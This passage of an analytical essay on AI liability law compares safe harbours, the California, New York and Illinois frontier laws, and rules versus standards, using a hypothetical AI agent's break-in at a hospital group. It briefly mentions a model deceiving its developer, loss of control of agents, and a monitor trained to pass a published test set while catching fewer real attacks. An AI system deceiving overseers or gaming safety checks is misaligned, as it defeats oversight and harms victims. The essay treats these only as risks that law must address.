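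The shield would not apply if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. It wouldn't need new documents for a model it didn't expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. The whole act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

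The bill requires the developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards but sets no minimum for either. It also requires the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so a company that switched off a promised monitor a month after release could argue that it had still met the condition.

The hospital group's $400 million loss is too small for the shield to apply, so its negligence claim would go ahead. If the property damage had reached $1.1 billion, the developer would owe nothing unless it had been reckless. The hospital group would therefore want to prove a smaller loss and the developer a larger one. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses almost the same figures to trigger strict liability.

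Developers couldn't pay the largest claims in full, which is the best argument for protecting them from those claims. But if a developer that could pay $20 billion caused a $100 billion disaster, this protection would deprive the victims of that money. The developer would also no longer need to avoid such a disaster to protect its $20 billion.

The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, after the bill missed a series of committee deadlines (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI had testified for the bill but had by then disavowed its safe harbour (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026).

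### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (*S. 2081*, 2025) covers only errors that an AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. But it has no minimum size of harm, and it would override state law.

Before deployment, the developer must publish a model specification and a model card describing the system's training data, tests and limitations. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and proper uses. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which is a standard. A developer could therefore end up arguing about industry custom to prove that it had earned a safe harbour.

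The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it does not bar claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The developer must also update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material kind of failure. A developer that misses that deadline loses the immunity only if the delay proximately causes a later harm.

The hospital group could sue under Lummis's bill, because no professional was using the agent to treat anyone when it broke in. The bill would matter more in the standoff Brian Anderson described between hospitals and developers. If a doctor relied on a model that recommended the wrong dose, the injured patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. The bill justifies this on the grounds that professionals are obliged to understand the tools they use. That is fair when the documentation warned of the error, but much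 less fair when the doctor had no practical way to spot it.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2025. Its own start date, 1 December 2025, passed without Congress enacting it.

### Ball's draft and independent verifiers

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft by the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, keeps the common law of tort, which it calls better suited to AI than "static regulations or licensure". In a lawsuit, the court should consider how the developer distributed the model and who had material control over it when it caused the harm. The draft creates no defence or presumption and leaves burdens of proof unchanged, so it is not a safe harbour, though people could easily mistake it for one. In the hospital case, if the developer ran the agent on its own servers and could have stopped it, the question of control would favour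 the hospital group.

The fixed duties in Ball's draft require developers to publish certain documents. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on frontier research in the past 36 months must publish a safety and security framework, including its criteria for stopping training or deployment. A developer that makes a language model for children, or that has 25 million monthly users and products minors might use, must publish a specification of how its models should behave. The Federal Trade Commission would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, but developers would have 30 days to correct minor technical faults.

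To make rules uniform, Ball's proposal, which is still a private draft, would bar states for three years from imposing new obligations on how developers build and release models in four areas: pricing algorithms, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. A developer would probably argue that "disclosure" covers the transparency reports that California now requires, while California could reply that its law isn't new. State negligence law would continue to apply.

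Under proposals for independent verification, an outside party would check a developer's work. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies set standards and certify developers who met them. Certification would have protected those developers in later injury suits. The bill did not become law before the legislature's two-year session ended in 2026. Fathom calls such bodies independent verification organisations. It wants plaintiffs to still be able to have their cases heard in court and judges to keep the power to redefine the law, which seems to rule out full immunity.

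Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts private verifiers only if the government approves them and can always step in when they fail. It also opposes overriding state law unless a strong federal framework replaces it.

### Four strengths of compliance

The law determines how much a certificate or published protocol counts in court. A legislature can let compliance give the developer full immunity, create a presumption that the plaintiff can rebut, serve as evidence for the jury, or have no effect.

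Suppose that in the hospital case the developer did everything on the official list, the list didn't mention a monitor, and a jury settles on a yearly risk of 2.2% without one. The monitor would have prevented $4.8 million a year in expected loss for $3 million, so leaving it out was a breach. It would have stopped 55% of such losses, which is enough for causation. Without a safe harbour, the hospital group would recover its $400 million.

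The last column of the table assumes instead that the jurors can't choose between the experts and that the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, as California does under *Barker*.

| What compliance counts for | Jury settles on 2.2% | Jury can't choose, and the developer has the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Developer wins, unless it was reckless | Developer wins, unless it was reckless |
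| Presumption of reasonable care | Hospital group wins | Developer wins |
| Evidence for the jury | Hospital group wins, unless the evidence lowers the estimate | Hospital group wins, unless the evidence tips the balance |
| No effect | Hospital group wins | Hospital group wins |

SB 3444 and the RISE Act both offer full immunity except for recklessness. Recklessness would be the main dispute in most large cases. The hospital group would look for emails showing that executives had seen the 2.5% estimate and decided to save the $3 million anyway. A trial about whether they consciously ignored a serious risk would need much of the same evidence as a trial about reasonable care, although the group would have to prove more.

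A presumption of reasonable care adds little in an ordinary negligence claim, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. It matters when another doctrine, such as *Barker* or the aggressive version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, has moved the burden of proof to the developer. It would also matter if the legislature required "clear and convincing" evidence to rebut it, because jurors who find both experts credible but lean towards 2.2% might not be that sure.

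American courts usually treat compliance as evidence, which could still decide a close case. If the certificate persuaded the jurors to lower their estimate from 2.2% to 2.0%, they would still find a breach. But on that estimate the monitor would have stopped only half of such losses, so the hospital group would fail to show that it would probably have prevented this one. Compliance can also have no effect, as in *Sullivan v. Werner*, a design defect case in which Pennsylvania courts kept evidence about industry standards from the jury.

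### The three state frontier laws

The laws enacted so far impose fixed duties but offer no safe harbour. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three and describes them as legislation about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) argues that the convergence matters more than the differences, which it calls minor but meaningful.

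| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
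| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research (KPMG, 2026), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

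Many of the duties are numerical or formal, so an official can check them without judging how safe a model is. Under AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish changes to its safety framework within 30 days and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. A transparency report must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company that fails to file its yearly disclosure statement pays $1,000 a day.

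The duties that bear most directly on safety let developers set their own standards. California's law lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but the company decides what its thresholds and safeguards will be. The law then requires the company to follow its framework. Illinois also requires an auditor to check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it during negotiations over the final version.

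*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's arrangement. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and acting too late could leave society exposed. California trusts companies to design their own practices because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to verify what the companies say. The report also notes that officials still have to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports.

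In the hospital case, leaving out the monitor would break California's law only if the developer's framework had promised one. The framework has to address only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so it might never mention break-ins of this size. Even if it did promise a monitor, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a third of the monitor's annual cost. Illinois's maximum rises to $3 million for later violations.

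The developer might not even have to report the break-in. Under both texts, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other categories cover harm on a catastrophic scale, certain breaches involving model weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Most of the 2026 break-ins probably fell outside them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

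### Using a breach in a lawsuit

A victim can't sue for a violation of any of the three laws. Illinois and New York expressly rule this out, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and California lets only its Attorney General recover the penalties. California does let employees sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting dangers, but the hospital group can't use that right.

California and Illinois also state that their laws don't limit rights or remedies under other law, so the hospital group could still sue for negligence there and cite the violation as evidence. The weight of that evidence would depend on which duty the developer had broken. A late filing would prove almost nothing about negligence, like the missing medical licence in *Brown v. Shyne*. A broken promise to monitor every agent would be directly connected to the loss, and a jury might well ask why the company had thought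 monitoring necessary when it made the promise.

Negligence per se would be harder to establish. The developer would argue that the legislature wanted to prevent disasters above $1 billion, and that a $400 million loss is a different kind of harm. It would also argue that a duty to follow a company's own plan isn't a safety rule in the ordinary sense. The hospital group could reply that SB 53's findings call for developers to take due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it would probably succeed only in getting the violation before the jury as ordinary evidence.

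Illinois's audits could provide that evidence. From 2028, the auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A plaintiff there could read about a missing safeguard before filing suit.

### Lists that go out of date

The most common objection to fixed rules is that they become outdated quickly. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition of frontier models would burden relatively harmless models. A threshold such as 10^26 operations covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper, whether or not they are near the frontier.

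California requires a yearly review of its definitions. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them, favouring tests that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Any change would require the legislature to amend the law. New York's new office may be able to move faster, and Fathom's expert verifiers could move faster still.

Updating the list faster reduces some of the certainty it was supposed to provide. A developer might train a model under one list, release it under a second and face a lawsuit under a third. A safe harbour could remove this uncertainty by applying the list in force at release, but the developer would then have little reason to install a safeguard that experts added a month later. The RISE Act handles this problem better than SB 3444 because its 30-day duty to update continues for as long as the developer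 wants the immunity.

The evidence dilemma is a good reason to require disclosure now and postpone detailed safety rules, but it is also a reason not to grant a safe harbour. If nobody knows yet which precautions work, legislators can't know which ones deserve immunity.

### Precautions that nobody listed

A second objection is that a shield removes the incentive to do more than the list requires. If developers only have to publish documents to qualify, the shield is worth most to the least careful of them. By the hospital group's figures, a developer without the monitor faces a 2.5% yearly chance of a $400 million claim, an expected cost of up to $10 million a year. A developer with the monitor expects to pay $1 million a year because juries make mistakes. Full immunity would save the first developer up to ten times as much as the second. Neither would then have a financial reason to pay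 for monitoring, apart from the risk of a recklessness claim or of losing customers.

Supporters can reply that negligence has a similar limit, since a developer that has taken reasonable care normally owes nothing and gains little by doing more. But under negligence a jury can consider a precaution that no legislator thought of, as Judge Hand did with the tugs' radios. Supporters can also add the monitor to the list, which works for known dangers. For unknown dangers, a presumption of reasonable care is safer than immunity, because the hospital group could still win by proving that the monitor was worth buying.

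The argument for granting immunity in exchange for disclosure has weakened since Lummis introduced the RISE Act. Three states now require safety disclosures without giving up any tort claims, and Miller reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law while it was still a bill. The RISE Act would still give doctors and lawyers a document that the state laws don't, describing the known ways a product fails. A legislature could require that document without granting immunity, though developers might write it less candidly if plaintiffs could use it against them.

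A shield also leaves victims without compensation. When Congress protected makers of childhood vaccines from most lawsuits in 1986, it addressed this problem by creating a fund for injured children, financed by a tax on each dose. A similar levy on the agent in the hospital case would need to raise about $4 million a year to cover the expected loss that remains with the monitor in place. Neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act includes such a levy.

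## Can developers know in advance what the law requires?

Supporters of fixed duties and supporters of strict liability both argue that developers could predict how their preferred rule would apply better than they could predict what a jury would consider reasonable care. Economists have worked out when the benefits of that predictability outweigh its drawbacks and how companies behave without it. Evidence from courts, laboratories, hospitals and insurers shows how closely practice matches the theory.

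### What it costs to write a rule

Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of when to work out which precautions are worthwhile. Lawmakers writing a rule do this once, whereas courts applying a standard do it again in every case that precedent hasn't settled. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so the better choice depends largely on how often the law will apply.

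Suppose a detailed rule about monitoring AI agents would cost $20 million to write, mostly for expert studies and hearings, while a standard of reasonable care would cost $2 million. Applying the rule would cost $100,000 per case, because a court only has to check whether the monitor was running. Applying the standard would cost $1 million per case, because both sides need experts.

| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
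|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20.5 million | $7 million |
| 20 | $22 million | $22 million |
| 100 | $30 million | $102 million |

The rule pays for itself after 20 cases. On these figures, a legislature should write rules for everyday harms, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, and leave catastrophes to a standard. Most frontier AI bills do the reverse, fixing thresholds and deadlines for catastrophic risks and leaving ordinary injuries to negligence or product liability.

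The bills are easier to defend if one counts decisions instead of lawsuits. Kaplow includes the cost of legal advice before people act, and a developer has to decide on precautions against disaster at every release, even if no disaster ever happens. If five companies each make four major releases a year, and advice costs $100,000 under the rule and $1 million under the standard, the rule saves $18 million in the first year, enough to cover its extra drafting cost. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law when finding out what it requires costs them little. For a disaster costing billions, that matters much more than the $18 million in drafting costs. Because catastrophes are rare, courts would seldom get the chance to make a standard for them more precise through precedent.

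Everyday harms are a weaker case for rules than their number suggests, because a rule is only worthwhile if the 20 cases are similar enough for it to cover them all. A rule about monitoring agents, for example, does nothing for a patient misled by a chatbot. The rule also has to last. If the technology changed so quickly that lawmakers had to spend the full $20 million again every year, the rule would need about 22 cases a year to be worthwhile. Kaplow's analysis therefore supports fixed duties for decisions that every developer makes repeatedly, such as what to test and report before a release, and a general standard for harms that are new or unlike one another.

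### What a developer does when it is unsure

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that companies can become too careless, as well as too cautious, when they can't tell where a court will draw the line. Lawyers often assume that this uncertainty makes companies too cautious.

The hospital case can show both results. On the hospital group's figures, the $3 million monitor cuts the yearly risk from 2.5% to 1.0%. Suppose another $1 million for extra reviewers would cut the risk to 0.9%. That extra million would prevent only $400,000 a year in expected loss, so spending $3 million is best for everyone together.

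The developer could face one of three hypothetical courts. The predictable court always requires exactly $3 million of safeguards. The erratic court makes the developer pay damages after every break-in if the developer spent nothing on safeguards, after 40% of break-ins if it spent $3 million, and after 5% if it spent $4 million. At the same spending levels, the lenient court makes the developer pay after 25%, 15% and 12% of break-ins, perhaps because victims struggle to trace the agent. The table gives the developer's yearly cost of safeguards plus expected damages.

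| Spending on safeguards | Expected loss to the hospital group | Predictable court | Erratic court | Lenient court | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| $3 million | $4 million | $3 million | $4.6 million | $3.6 million | $7 million |
| $4 million | $3.6 million | $4 million | $4.2 million | $4.4 million | $7.6 million |

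The developer spends $3 million if it faces the predictable court and nothing if it faces the lenient one. It spends $4 million if it faces the erratic court, because the extra million removes most of its risk of an adverse verdict, although it barely changes the risk of a break-in.

Calfee and Craswell put this in a formula. Let x be the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) the harm it can expect to cause and F(x) the chance that a court will find that it took too much. If x* is the best level of risk for society, the company's gain from going slightly beyond x* is

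[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The left-hand term is the extra harm the company expects not to pay for, which encourages it to take more risk. The right-hand term is the increase in its chance of paying for the entire loss, which encourages it to take less. Either can be larger. Courts that are right on average don't solve the problem, because errors in the two directions don't cancel out. Calfee and Craswell give an example in which the errors are perfectly symmetrical and companies are still likely to be too cautious.

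Under strict liability, the developer spends $3 million even if it knows nothing about how courts judge care. This is a good argument for strict liability, since the developer has to predict only its own model's behaviour. But the argument holds only if victims can show which agent caused their loss and the developer can pay.

The erratic court is also less realistic than the lenient one. The 40% figure rests on the assumption that a developer that spent $3 million would owe the whole $400 million if a jury thought it should have spent $4 million. Calfee and Craswell compare this with a rule under which a defendant pays only for the additional harm its shortfall caused. The extra million would have prevented one loss in ten, so the developer would owe $40 million. Its total yearly cost would be about $3.2 million, and it would have no reason to spend more. Companies under this rule are never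 too cautious. Ordinary proof of causation has a similar effect. If extra reviewers would have stopped only one break-in in ten, the hospital group could hardly show that they would probably have stopped this one. Unless courts relax proof of causation, as Judge Calabresi did in *Zuchowicz*, uncertainty about care seems more likely to make developers careless than overcautious.

The usual remedy for rare verdicts is to multiply damages by one over the chance of liability. The lenient court would hold a developer that spent $3 million liable after 15% of break-ins, so it would multiply damages by about 6.7. The developer's yearly cost would then be $16.7 million if it spent nothing, $7.0 million if it spent $3 million and $6.9 million if it spent $4 million, so it would overspend. Doubling the damages would be enough to make it choose $3 million. Calfee and Craswell prove that, where defendants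 pay for the whole loss, the right multiplier is always smaller than the usual one and sometimes less than 1. To calculate it, a court would need to know the chance of liability at each level of care. Weil's punitive damages avoid this problem under strict liability but would face it if a state added them to negligence.

### Who wants clarity

In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov explain why large companies with good lawyers sometimes accept a less favourable law if it is clear. Greater uncertainty raises the chance that a regulator will reject what a company has done, and the company gains nothing by exceeding the requirement by a wide margin. Under the erratic court, for example, the developer's best option costs $4.2 million a year, so it would prefer a clear rule requiring $4 million of safeguards, even though reasonable care should require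 only $3 million.

A developer facing the lenient court would not want a clear rule requiring the monitor, because it would raise the developer's yearly cost from $2.5 million to $3 million. So when AI companies ask for clear standards, that is some evidence that they fear juries or expect a clear rule to be easy to meet.

*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, finds that lower uncertainty tends to lead companies to take more compliant positions and to increase their private gains, which favours fixed duties. Economic models of enforcement provide a counterargument. If the line is perfectly clear, companies do whatever is permitted, however little they gain, and avoid whatever is prohibited, however much they would have gained. Some doubt about the line lets companies with the most to gain take the risk. This is not very reassuring for frontier AI, because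 the company with the most to gain from releasing a model isn't necessarily the one whose model does the most good.

### Rules and standards in the laboratory

Calfee and Craswell predicted that uncertainty about a legal limit can make people either too cautious or not cautious enough. The results of a 2016 experiment fit this prediction. Small variations in the limit made participants more cautious than was efficient, and larger ones made them less cautious than was efficient. Fewer participants chose the efficient level of caution as the variation grew.

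Ambiguous rules also give people an excuse not to comply. *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) reports experiments on costly rules with 3,226 American online workers. Participants complied substantially less when a rule was ambiguous. Seeing someone else bend or break the rule also reduced compliance, but seeing someone obey it did not increase compliance. Combining ambiguity with a bad example had no greater effect than either alone, which suggests that many people comply until they have an excuse not to. Participants also disapproved less of people who bent an ambiguous rule. If engineers respond similarly, a company policy requiring "adequate testing" would be easier to evade under deadline pressure than one that lists the tests.

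Other results are less favourable to rules. Feldman and Harel (2008) found that rules and standards affected compliance differently only when participants also had information about social norms. This may matter for frontier developers, which watch one another closely.

Precise instructions are harder to evade, and they can also help people do a job well. *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (Boussalis, Feldman and Smith, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants edited a document. The researchers expected specific instructions to increase compliance but harm performance and trust when combined with monitoring, and to work better when combined with an appeal to good faith. According to the published version, specific instructions improved performance compared with a vague standard when participants needed guidance, as they did in editing.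 Frontier developers need guidance about as much as anyone, but on many safety questions nobody yet knows enough to write specific instructions.

*Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019) compared liability rules in an experiment. Participants could benefit themselves by taking actions that might harm others. They faced no law, strict liability, or a negligence rule that made them pay only when the harm exceeded the benefit. In some sessions, enforcement was so weak that the expected penalty shouldn't have deterred a selfish person. An earlier version of the paper reported that both rules strengthened considerate behaviour and suggested that strict liability had the greater effect.

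These participants made decisions involving small sums without legal advice, whereas a frontier developer can hire people to estimate the odds in the table above. The experiments are better evidence about the employees who carry out a safety policy than about the executives who approve it.

### How predictable factor tests are in court

Trademark law has a multi-factor test that judges apply often and explain in writing. Each federal appeals circuit has its own list of six to thirteen factors for deciding whether one company's mark is likely to confuse another's customers. Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, collected 331 district court opinions from 2000 to 2004 and recorded how each judge ruled on every factor.

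In the 192 opinions that followed a trial by a judge or a request for a preliminary injunction, whether the judge thought the two trademarks were similar was enough to classify 173 outcomes (90%) correctly, even though judges routinely wrote that no single factor was decisive. Adding whether the goods were closely related raised this to 96%, and using five factors raised it to 97%. The plaintiff lost in all 71 opinions where similarity didn't favour the plaintiff, and won in all 65 where the marks were similar and the defendant had meant to confuse people.

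These figures depend on findings that a judge makes only at the end of a case, so they don't show how well a lawyer could predict the result beforehand. A lawyer who knew how the judge would rule on similarity could predict the outcome in nine cases out of ten, but before a product launch the lawyer has to guess that ruling too. Beebe also found signs that judges decide the case on a few factors and then adjust their findings on the others to match, which he calls "stampeding". If a judge adjusts a factor to fit the result, that factor will seem to predict it.

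The plaintiff's chances also varied by region. Plaintiffs won on the factors in 37% of opinions from district courts in the Second Circuit, compared with 51% elsewhere, and in 64% of opinions from the Ninth Circuit, compared with 43% elsewhere. Different kinds of cases may reach different courts, and Beebe warns against reading too much into win rates, but he thinks the different tests appear to produce different outcomes. AI developers would face the same difficulty if each state adopted its own list of factors. However, Beebe recommends a single national factor test, so his evidence supports uniformity and not necessarily bright-line rules.

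The same method gives a more encouraging picture of fair use. *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions, 1978-2005* (Beebe, 2008) examined 306 opinions. Extending the count to 2019 gives 579 opinions from 435 cases, about 40% of which found fair use. Market harm, the fourth factor, correlated most strongly with the outcome (0.85), followed by the purpose of the use (0.80), the amount taken (0.71) and the nature of the work (0.35). In the 44 opinions where purpose and market harm pointed in opposite directions, the outcome followed market harm half the time and purpose 36% of the time.

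In fair use cases, judges mostly acknowledged when a factor weighed against their conclusion instead of making every factor fit it. Their political leanings had no measurable connection with their rulings. Appeals courts reversed 34% of the decisions they reviewed up to 2005 and 27% from 2006 to 2019. These rates are ordinary for federal civil cases and don't suggest that the test is unworkable. Since the Supreme Court's 1994 *Campbell* decision, 75 of the 78 unreversed rulings that decided the defence and found the use transformative also found it fair.

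Even a well-developed test such as fair use leaves developers uncertain when the facts are new, as *Bartz* and *Kadrey* showed. Courts also repeat old mistakes. In 37 opinions after *Campbell*, they still cited the presumption against commercial copying without noticing that the Supreme Court had discredited it.

The fair use record supports the multi-factor position, provided that there are enough cases. Courts wrote about 14 fair use opinions a year for 42 years, and the reasons they gave showed lawyers which factors mattered. AI developers can expect similar guidance on common harms, such as dangerous chatbot conversations, but not on catastrophes. Even for common harms, settlements and unexplained jury verdicts will slow the process.

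*Trademark Confusion Revealed* finds that judges can use actual confusion, similarity and competitive proximity as rules of thumb, and it proposes safe harbours for descriptive and expressive uses. An AI statute could take a similar middle course by keeping a factor test but stating which two or three factors normally decide the case, so that developers would know where to focus their effort.

### Guidelines for doctors

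Doctors offer a useful comparison for AI developers because they have worked with published guidance and uncertain liability for decades. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams, Brandenburg and colleagues, 1995) reviewed 259 malpractice claims and found that clinical guidelines played a part in only 17. Lawyers used them against the doctor in 12 of these and in the doctor's defence in 4. In this small sample, guidelines without any special legal status therefore helped plaintiffs more than defendants. This fits Hurwitz and Lu's doubts about relying on voluntary standards for protection.

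In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), Michael Frakes studied states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national custom. After the change, the gap between a state's treatment rates and the national rates shrank by 30% to 50%. Doctors evidently responded to the new standard even though no statute listed the treatments it required. This supports Bryan Choi's suggestion that courts judge AI developers by customary care, but frontier developers don't yet have a visible national practice to follow, as the doctors did. Frakes also found no change in patients' health after treatment rates converged.

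### Letting a machine predict the verdict

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett (2017) argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* that technology will make the choice between rules and standards obsolete, because law will be as flexible as a standard and as clear as a rule. Legislators would state a broad goal, and a system trained on large amounts of data would turn it into a specific command for each situation, which they call a "microdirective". A driver might see a speed limit calculated for that road, weather and driver. An AI developer could submit its agent's design and learn before release whether the agent needed the $3 million monitor.

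Lim (2023), in *Trademark Confusion Simplified*, argues that AI and experimental psychology could reduce bias and inconsistency in multi-factor trademark tests. *Trademark Confusion Revealed* proposes using empirical studies of past cases as training data. That could work for trademarks, where hundreds of opinions record findings on each factor, but a tool for predicting frontier AI verdicts would have very little training data.

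In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy but not by precedent. Prompts telling the model to behave more like a judge didn't change its results.

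A developer that had relied on GPT-4o's answer would therefore have known the precedents but mispredicted the judges' decisions. Current models are far more capable, and one trained for the purpose might also predict how sympathy affects those decisions. Its prediction would be a probability, which would be useful but would leave the developer facing the uncertainty that Calfee and Craswell described.

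Consistency is another difficulty. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal language changed substantially with the wording of the prompt, the method of extracting the answer and the choice of model. A government could address this by approving one system and one form of question and requiring courts to accept the answer. This would give developers certainty, but the answer would be a rule in Kaplow's sense, because its content would be settled before anyone acted. Casey and Niblett's idea could make rules much cheaper to write and far more detailed, but someone would still have to decide what the system should aim for, including how to weigh a hospital's losses against benefits to people who never pay for the agent.

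### What insurers will cover

Insurers must price uncertainty, so their decisions are a practical test of how predictable liability is. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and losses connected with generative AI from general business liability cover. Two months earlier, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions.

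Other insurers sell cover, usually for risks they can test. Armilla, which arranges policies through Lloyd's of London, has offered to pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, audits agents against its own published standard and offers up to $50 million of cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is $100 million less than the hospital group's loss.

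The exclusions are weaker evidence of an unpredictable legal standard than they might seem. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, said that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at a single company, but not a failure that caused thousands of losses at once. A clearer law wouldn't make such a failure less likely, and strict liability would add to the insurers' exposure.

The legal test affects how accurately an insurer can price a single loss. Suppose an insurer thinks that the yearly chance of a $400 million break-in is between 0.5% and 2%, and that a jury would hold the developer liable for between 10% and 60% of break-ins. Under strict liability, the expected payout is between $2 million and $8 million a year, a fourfold range. Under negligence, it is between $200,000 and $4.8 million, a 24-fold range. The insurer would pay less on average under negligence, but strict liability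 leaves it one unknown to estimate instead of two. Full immunity would make the payout easiest to predict, because the hospital group would bear the loss.

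## Can developers meet the test without being safe?

The calculations about predictability assumed that a developer responds to the law by deciding how much to spend on safety. But it can also spend money on passing the test without becoming safer. Each kind of liability rule can be gamed in different ways, some much easier for outsiders to detect than others.

### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case of a company gaming a numerical rule. American regulations limited the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions to 0.07 grams per mile. Testers measured emissions in a laboratory, where a car on rollers followed a published driving pattern. Volkswagen's software detected the test by tracking the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and then switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down,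 and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation on 18 September 2015. About 482,000 American cars had the software, and Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million worldwide did.

Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and confessed only after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

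Passing the laboratory test didn't excuse Volkswagen, because the regulations also banned "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. That definition is a standard, and without it the company could have argued that its cars had met the limit.

The same thing could happen in the hospital case. Suppose a statute required every agent to run a monitor that catches 90% of the break-in attempts in a published collection. The $3 million monitor would pass, but so would a $500,000 monitor that the developer had trained on that collection, even if it removed only a fifth as much risk in real use. On the hospital group's figures, the cheap monitor would cut the yearly risk from 2.5% to 2.2%, and the expensive one to 1.0%. Choosing the cheap one would save the developer $2.5 million a year and add $4.8 million a year to the hospital group's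 expected loss.

### Why tax law adds standards to its rules

Most behaviour near a legal line is open and involves no fraud. A developer that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations does not break a law whose threshold is 10^26. Tax lawyers have the longest experience with people staying just within a legal line, and David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, drew a general argument from it in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999).

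People who draft tax rules often leave out unusual transactions because covering them isn't worth the effort. But if a rule happens to tax one of these transactions lightly, a transaction that would have happened once a year can happen thousands of times once advisers find it. This complicates Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards, which depends on how often a situation arises. Drafters respond with more rules, which have gaps of their own. Weisbach's remedy is to keep the rules fairly simple and add a standard that lets officials disregard a transaction that follows the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose.

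Courts did much the same in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory created a company, passed shares through it and dissolved it within days, so that a taxable dividend looked like a corporate reorganisation. Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible. He still ruled against her because her transaction wasn't what Congress had meant by a reorganisation, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

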